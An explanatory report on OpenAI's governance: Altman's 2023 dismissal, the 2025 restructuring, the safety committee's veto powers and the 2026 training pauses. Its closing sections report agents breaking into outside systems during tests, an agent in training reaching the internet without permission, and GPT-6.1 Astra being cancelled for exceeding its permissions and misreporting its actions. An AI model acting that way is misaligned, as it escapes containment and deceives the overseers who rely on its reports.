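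Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors left in 2023, and by November the board had six members, so four votes were enough to remove him. The members were Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of the website Quora) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur).

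The independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, asked Sutskever to put his evidence in writing. He produced a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear", according to testimony quoted by the Marketing AI Institute.

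At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They had not invited Brockman to the call. They removed him as chairman but wanted him to keep his job at the company. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

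Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people were leaving, including research director Jakub Pachocki.

### From the dismissal to the return

Over the weekend, OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors to bring Altman back. Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Kwon told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever recalled Toner saying something to this effect.

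Her answer infuriated many people, but it was consistent with the documents that investors had signed. The directors had promised to put the mission ahead of the company's survival if the two ever conflicted. It is less clear whether they conflicted that weekend. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that he did not consider that weekend to be such a case.

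The directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly disputed this and says she did not arrange the call with Anthropic. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday 19 November the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the livestreaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues from OpenAI would join it to lead a new AI research team. It was also willing to hire any other OpenAI employee.

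By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

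The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Because OpenAI was a private company, its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange, so this was a rare chance to turn years of pay into cash. If most of the staff had left and the buyers had withdrawn, their shares might have been worth very little. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

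This gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but it does not prove that they signed for the money. Many admired him, and the directors had given them almost no explanation for the dismissal. Sutskever, who also held a stake, denied that he had worried about losing it. Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, had organised the letter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, a summary of the day's evidence.

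Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

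### The dispute over motive

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It did not attribute the decision to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

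WilmerHale could interview the people involved and read internal documents, but its clients got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Outsiders can judge the review only from OpenAI's summary.

The former directors' testimony largely matches the firm's finding on trust. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and told the court, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra.

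Some of their complaints had little to do with the safety of models. According to McCauley's testimony, Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. This followed a paper on AI safety that Toner had co-written in October 2023, which mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Altman objected to the paper because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Sutskever thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing Toner.

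Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said she was uneasy about a proposed deal to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men had disclosed that interest and did not vote, following the normal procedure for a conflict of interest. Zilis still found the deal "super out of left field", since Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale.

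Altman rejected this picture of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury.

None of the main witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute, and Zilis has four children with Musk, who had since founded a competitor to OpenAI. Sutskever's evidence is harder to dismiss as partisan, because he confirmed the accusations in his memo even though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers. But much of his evidence was second-hand. He relied heavily on Murati and did not check several of her stories with the other people involved.

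Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the board's motive for dismissing Altman. They point to press reports that the directors believed he was commercialising products too quickly and without enough openness. They also concede that the directors may have had other reasons, writing that "perhaps they just did not like him".

The two accounts are closer than they look. WilmerHale's conclusion rules out a dismissal over a particular dangerous product, and no witness described one. But the directors' main task was to make sure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and they depended on what Altman told them to do it. If they could not trust him to say accurately whether a model had been reviewed, they had a safety problem even if the model was harmless.

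David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was needed. If that was true, Schizer said, a nonprofit board whose mission includes safety could not accept it, even if the model later proved safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he had been asked to assume these facts, but his point about the duties of such a board does not depend on whether they are true.

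The directors therefore probably acted mainly because they had lost trust in Altman, and safety was one reason trust mattered so much to them. The dismissal did not test whether the board could stop a release, since the directors had not voted to withhold a model and Altman had not defied an order to withhold one.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft return as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

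On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that he had three years to bring his claims, and that the jury believed he had known about the alleged conduct for longer than that. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

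The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. It also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Nobody had asked the jurors whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The judge had warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

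The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict neither confirms nor refutes what Toner, McCauley and Murati said about Altman in their testimony. The case also left open whether a donor can enforce a nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions, but the court did not have to decide whether that was true.

### Why legal control was not enough

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale later concluded that they had acted within it. No investor could vote them out. They could have kept their seats, refused to reinstate him and retained the OpenAI name and the nonprofit's rights in its technology. But they could not make employees stay, and Microsoft was offering those employees jobs. California law voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

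Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Researchers who leave a laboratory normally have to find investors and wait for computers before they can compete. Microsoft, which already had rights to some of OpenAI's technology, would have given Altman's group money and computers immediately. The directors would have kept a laboratory with perhaps 70 employees, and it would still have depended on Microsoft, which would have hired the rest, for its computers. Thrive and the other investors had no votes either, but they could refuse to put in more money.

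*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and partners with a large share in a company's future profits. OpenAI had protected its directors against stockholders, but not against staff and a supplier who also stood to gain from growth. The chapter argues that this problem is especially serious in AI, where companies depend on scarce researchers and on the computers of a few large technology firms.

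The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They surprised their largest partner, told staff little about their reasons and picked an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe "an evil coup". Sutskever, who had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

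Better preparation might have changed the result. If the directors had given specific examples of dishonesty on the first day, and had arranged for Murati and a few senior researchers to defend the decision publicly, fewer people might have signed the letter. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against nonprofit control than it first appears. But preparation would not have removed the job offers from Microsoft or the employees' interest in the share sale. It would also have meant telling more people in advance, which would have made Altman more likely to find out. Sutskever had kept his memo secret because he expected Altman to stop the plan if he heard of it.

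The dismissal probably had the opposite effect on safety from the one the directors wanted. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Murati and Sutskever left that year and founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter see the dismissal as a case of directors undermining the mission they were supposed to protect, although Altman might have made some of the same changes if they had never dismissed him.

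Delaying one model would have been a much smaller step than dismissing a popular founder. Few researchers would give up their jobs and shares over a three-month delay, so the directors might have won such a dispute. They would still have needed staff to tell them about the model in time and to carry out the decision.

Employees' loyalty to Altman protected him from the OpenAI directors whose job was to oversee him, much as researchers' loyalty to Demis Hassabis had helped protect DeepMind from its owner. The directors could remove Altman as chief executive, but he could rebuild much of the company at Microsoft with the people who had built it. Once 700 of them had said they would leave, the directors faced keeping legal control of a company without most of its staff.

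## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the powers of its safety committee

After Altman's return, the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's business, but within about a year its new board was planning to give up that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to reconsider. In October 2025 they accepted a compromise that reduced the nonprofit's say over the business as a whole but confirmed its veto over releases it considers unsafe.

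### From the Superalignment team to the Safety and Security Committee

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Safety researchers at an AI company compete for chips with the people who train and run its products, so a guaranteed share would have let the team plan experiments without arguing for computing power each time.

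OpenAI disbanded the team on 17 May 2024, the same week both its leaders left. The team was still short of resources at the time, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, an entry on a Japanese site that catalogues corporate misconduct. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Management had made the promise, and the team had no way to enforce it.

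Eleven days later the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its first members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman, the chief executive whose releases the committee was supposed to judge. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

The board corrected both problems in September 2024. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The directors set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

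A board can usually cancel its own resolutions, so the committee's new powers depended on the directors' continued support. Three months later, OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that a new public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have no special power to choose the company's directors or stop a release.

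OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. Investors disliked its capped-profit structure, which was unfamiliar and limited their returns. In April 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, with part of the money conditional on a restructuring.

OpenAI could not restructure solely to suit its investors, because a charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the restructuring plan in October 2024, when news of it emerged, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was responsible for the charitable assets OpenAI held in his state.

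Opponents of the plan therefore wrote to the two attorneys general. *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025 by Not For Private Gain, a campaign of lawyers and former OpenAI staff, argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. The letter quoted an earlier statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If the letter is right about OpenAI's purpose, the company could not justify the plan merely by showing that it needed the money to build AGI.

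A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

OpenAI had already changed the plan by the time it sent that response. On 5 May 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Delaware later attributed this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

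The campaigners thought this control might mean very little. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's board had managed the old business directly, but as a controlling stockholder, the nonprofit would mainly choose the people who managed the new one. State attorneys general would lose influence too, because they supervise charities and can reach a charity's business only through the charity's powers over it.

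### The Foundation's stake and its control

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). It works like a contract. A state court in San Francisco hears any disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Jennings formally declined to object to the restructuring, subject to largely the same conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists them. OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

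The Foundation received 26 percent of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

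In exchange, the Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Its earlier direct stake was only about 2 percent, according to a 2023 press report, so the new terms leave it better off if OpenAI is moderately successful. If OpenAI earns the enormous profits its founders designed the caps for, the Foundation will receive about a quarter of them, or less if its stake shrinks. Under the old rules, it might have received most of them.

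The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. It pays off if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better, and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

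The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove any of them, regardless of how much of the company the Foundation owns. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it described the Foundation as having "ceded 74% control".

Other stockholders can also remove the company's directors, but the charter, as Not For Private Gain describes it, requires a two-thirds vote and prevents stockholders from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26 percent to oppose a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. If later share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 20 percent, about 83 percent of the remaining shares would be enough.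 In either case, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Investors cannot vote on the Foundation's own directors, who still elect their successors. Fried and Reiter therefore describe OpenAI's mission guardians as "fully insulated". They argue that OpenAI tried to curb the guardians' power in 2025 but could do little because it began as a regulated nonprofit, so the guardians could still harm both the investors and the mission.

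The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to alter its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or a material part of its assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote on directors, and to amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N shares. Without these vetoes, the company could keep the Class N shares in place but make them worthless.

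These arrangements last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The state can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so if California objected, it would probably have to go to court.

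### The safety clause in the charter

OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). An ordinary public benefit corporation, by contrast, can weigh the danger of a release against the money it would bring in.

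Suppose a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion. A director who voted against the delay because of the loss to stockholders would violate the charter, even if the board had considered the matter carefully.

The director could still reach the same result for a different reason. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director might sincerely believe that OpenAI must earn money to stay ahead of less careful competitors, or that the new model will help doctors and scientists. The charter allows both arguments because they concern the mission. The clause limits the reasons directors may rely on, but it often will not determine how they vote.

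A written record of those reasons would help outsiders check whether the directors had followed the rule. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the SSC to document important decisions when it makes them and to show that it had considered only the mission. The memorandum does not mention such records.

The clause also does not define "safety and security issues". The phrase clearly covers testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but it may or may not cover an agreement to sell models to an army. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to other areas where money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. On matters outside the clause, the directors balance the mission against other interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do.

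Stockholders with enough shares could sue if the directors broke the rule, but they would have little reason to, since the rule requires directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation also owns enough shares to sue, but it could more easily replace the directors.

An attorney general is a more likely plaintiff. California can go to court if OpenAI breaks the memorandum, and both states can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by keeping company directors who ignore safety. To win a case about a particular release, a state would probably need evidence that financial reasons influenced the decision, and directors are unlikely to write such reasons down.

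The clause is easier to protect from amendment than to enforce in court. According to Not For Private Gain, it is in the same article of the charter as the company's mission, and the company cannot change any provision of that article without the Foundation's approval.

### What the SSC may demand

Under the memorandum, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees and reviews how OpenAI and the businesses it controls handle safety and security when they develop and release models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt the release of a model or AI system.

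The SSC may require further safeguards or delay a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in Delaware's wording. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. If staff test a new model and conclude that its hacking ability falls below the level at which the policy requires extra safeguards, the SSC can still insist on more tests, better monitoring of users or a delay. This power is useful because OpenAI writes its thresholds in advance, when it cannot foresee every danger, and because a committee that could only check whether staff had followed the policy would be limited by any flaws in it.

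The agreements are less clear about the committee's powers before a release. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure that either state's terms mention is halting a release. An order to stop training a model, or to stop staff from using it inside the company, might count as a way to reduce a risk, or it might fall outside the committee's powers. The contract or the 2024 resolution could settle this, but neither is public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant terms of the contract.

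The committee's authority also does not extend to Microsoft. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Now Microsoft's rights run until 2032, and it can independently sell products based on AGI. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, called the nonprofit's loss of exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss" in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025. The loss affects safety as well as profits, because the published terms do not give the SSC a way to stop Microsoft from releasing a product. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the review group it shared with OpenAI.

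OpenAI's management cannot easily overrule the committee's decisions. Investors cannot remove its members, because they serve as directors of the Foundation. If stockholders voted D'Angelo off the company's board, for instance, he could remain on the Foundation's board and on the committee.

The Foundation's board has more influence over the committee. It cannot remove the committee's power to halt releases without breaking the memorandum, but it can make other material changes to the committee's authority after notifying California. The published terms also do not protect individual members. They require only that the chair be a director of the Foundation and not of the company, so the Foundation's board could probably replace a committee it considered too strict with a more lenient one.

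Kolter, as chair, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This partly addresses a problem with the old board, whose members learned of some releases late or not at all. But it does not help if managers withhold something from the company's directors, because he is entitled only to what the directors receive.

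The Foundation can do its own checks if it has the staff. A support agreement entitles it to free use of the company's research, models and employees where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. When Whitmer was interviewed, the SSC had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and he thought leaving four volunteers to do the work alone would be a serious failure.

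### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is most useful when different people sit on the two boards. Before July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Three of the SSC's four members were therefore also directors of the company whose releases they could stop.

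The memorandum gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's published description of its structure suggested that an existing director would meet this requirement by leaving the company's board.

Instead, in July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). The Foundation then had eleven directors. Two did not serve on the company's board, as the agreements required, but the number who served on both boards had risen from seven to nine. The agreements set a minimum for directors who serve only on the Foundation's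 board and no maximum for those who serve on both.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps its mission and commercial success advance together. A reasonable argument for this is that people who attend the company's board meetings know its plans, finances and managers, while a completely separate board might hear about a model only when it was ready for sale.

The drawback is that the same people have to think about the company in two ways. As company directors, they help set its strategy, raise its money and judge its chief executive by its results, and on most questions they may give stockholders' interests considerable weight. On safety questions, they must disregard those interests. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

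Training can teach directors which interests count, but it is less likely to change how they see a risk after they have spent a year working towards a launch. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them becomes "effectively meaningless", because they would be supervising themselves.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, although the failure of that dismissal gives the present directors reason to be careful about trying anything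 similar.

The directors' outside interests are another concern. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides which relationships would do so. Not For Private Gain says that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and that this may create conflicts of interest. The chief executive of a bank that relies on OpenAI's models is not a neutral judge of whether to release them, although the bank would not necessarily want them released too early, since it could suffer if they failed.

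### State supervision as a reply to the critics

The best reply to these criticisms is that the directors no longer answer only to each other. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior managers of the company four times a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year, which is more than Delaware law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. If the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could argue that its members had breached their duty to the Foundation's mission, and the members' seats on the company's board would not be a defence.

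The SSC's veto also binds the company, which makes it stronger than the advice of DeepMind's reviewers or a promise of computing power that management can quietly break. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. A cautious director no longer has to dismiss the chief executive, because the committee can hold back a single model, which staff and investors are much more likely to accept.

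State supervision is slower than the decisions it covers. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell California before releasing a model, and officials who meet the company's managers every three months may learn of a dispute only after the model is on sale. They also rely mainly on information OpenAI chooses to give them, although they can demand more when the Foundation proposes a major change such as giving up control. A lawsuit could punish a bad decision or force OpenAI to change its governance, but it would rarely come in time to stop a release.

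A future attorney general might also take less interest. California could agree to end the memorandum or choose not to enforce it, and the agreement gives the public no right to demand enforcement. The states can hold the Foundation's directors accountable for neglecting their duties, but they cannot do the committee's work, because only the SSC's members are in a position to see the test results, question the staff and order a delay before a model is released.

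## How OpenAI's safety oversight worked in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models and shelved another model a few weeks before its planned release. Company staff announced and explained all three decisions. The public record does not show that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the Foundation's board that can halt a release, played a part in any of them.

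### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind its release decisions, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tests models for three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

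Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

Staff report the test results and the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It aims to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk.

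The SAG is not independent of management. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". But OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If an executive overruled the SAG, colleagues would therefore probably find out.

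The SSC is the last step in the oversight process. Under the Framework, it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. The Framework does not require management to show the committee a model before release, but in practice the committee seems to see at least some models by then. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. He also testified that it had often asked for more data "prior to final review", and that these requests for data had held models back.

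OpenAI wrote the Framework before its restructuring, so the text omits the committee's power to halt a release that meets the company's own thresholds. The decision-making chain was apparently still the same in November 2026, when *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. The policy applies to models released outside the company and only in some cases to models used inside it. OpenAI (2026) said that its earlier policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer policy, but only the older one includes the promise to stop developing a model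 with Critical abilities until suitable safeguards exist.

### The first pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, as the company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, a research model, so a veto over releases could not have prevented this. The important decisions were about testing. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company fixed a related fault in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain, which collected these details, could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

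On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the July incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its next model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the two-week pause to late July, so the public probably learned of it only afterwards.

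OpenAI also promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework and to monitor its models more closely. The new monitoring would take about 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Two research leaders, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and vice president Amelia Glaese, explained the changes to reporters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Glaese as saying that "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". It is not publicly known which executive ordered the pause, and there is no sign that the SSC asked for it, though it could have done so privately.

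OpenAI then faced an arguably harder decision than the pause. The Framework called for a halt to the development of any model with Critical cyber abilities until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month.

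OpenAI can reply that it described stronger safeguards for Astra before releasing it. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised these safeguards without first writing the general standard it had promised. An independent committee could reasonably have insisted on the standard before the release. It is not publicly known whether the SSC considered doing so.

### The second pause

On 20 September an agent in training that should have had no access to the live internet sent questions to a public chatbot. Automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety rules.

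OpenAI then extended the pause to all training and testing of its most capable models, and to any use of them with software tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company would not restart until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own system to look for other gaps. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added two independent layers of blocking.

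OpenAI described this as the company's own decision. Kahn reported that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, announced on social media that the models would stay switched off until the company had "hardened our systems further". Again, the public record shows no involvement by the SSC.

The committee's part-time directors could not have reacted within minutes, but they could have taken part in the decision to restart, which OpenAI had more than a week to consider. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, but it is unclear from the published terms whether it can order a halt to training or internal testing, which is what both pauses involved.

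### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, during the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help.

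Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that one tested whether the model stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. These faults are especially serious in a model meant to work alone, because users rely on its account of what it did.

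The decision had a commercial cost. It became public the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

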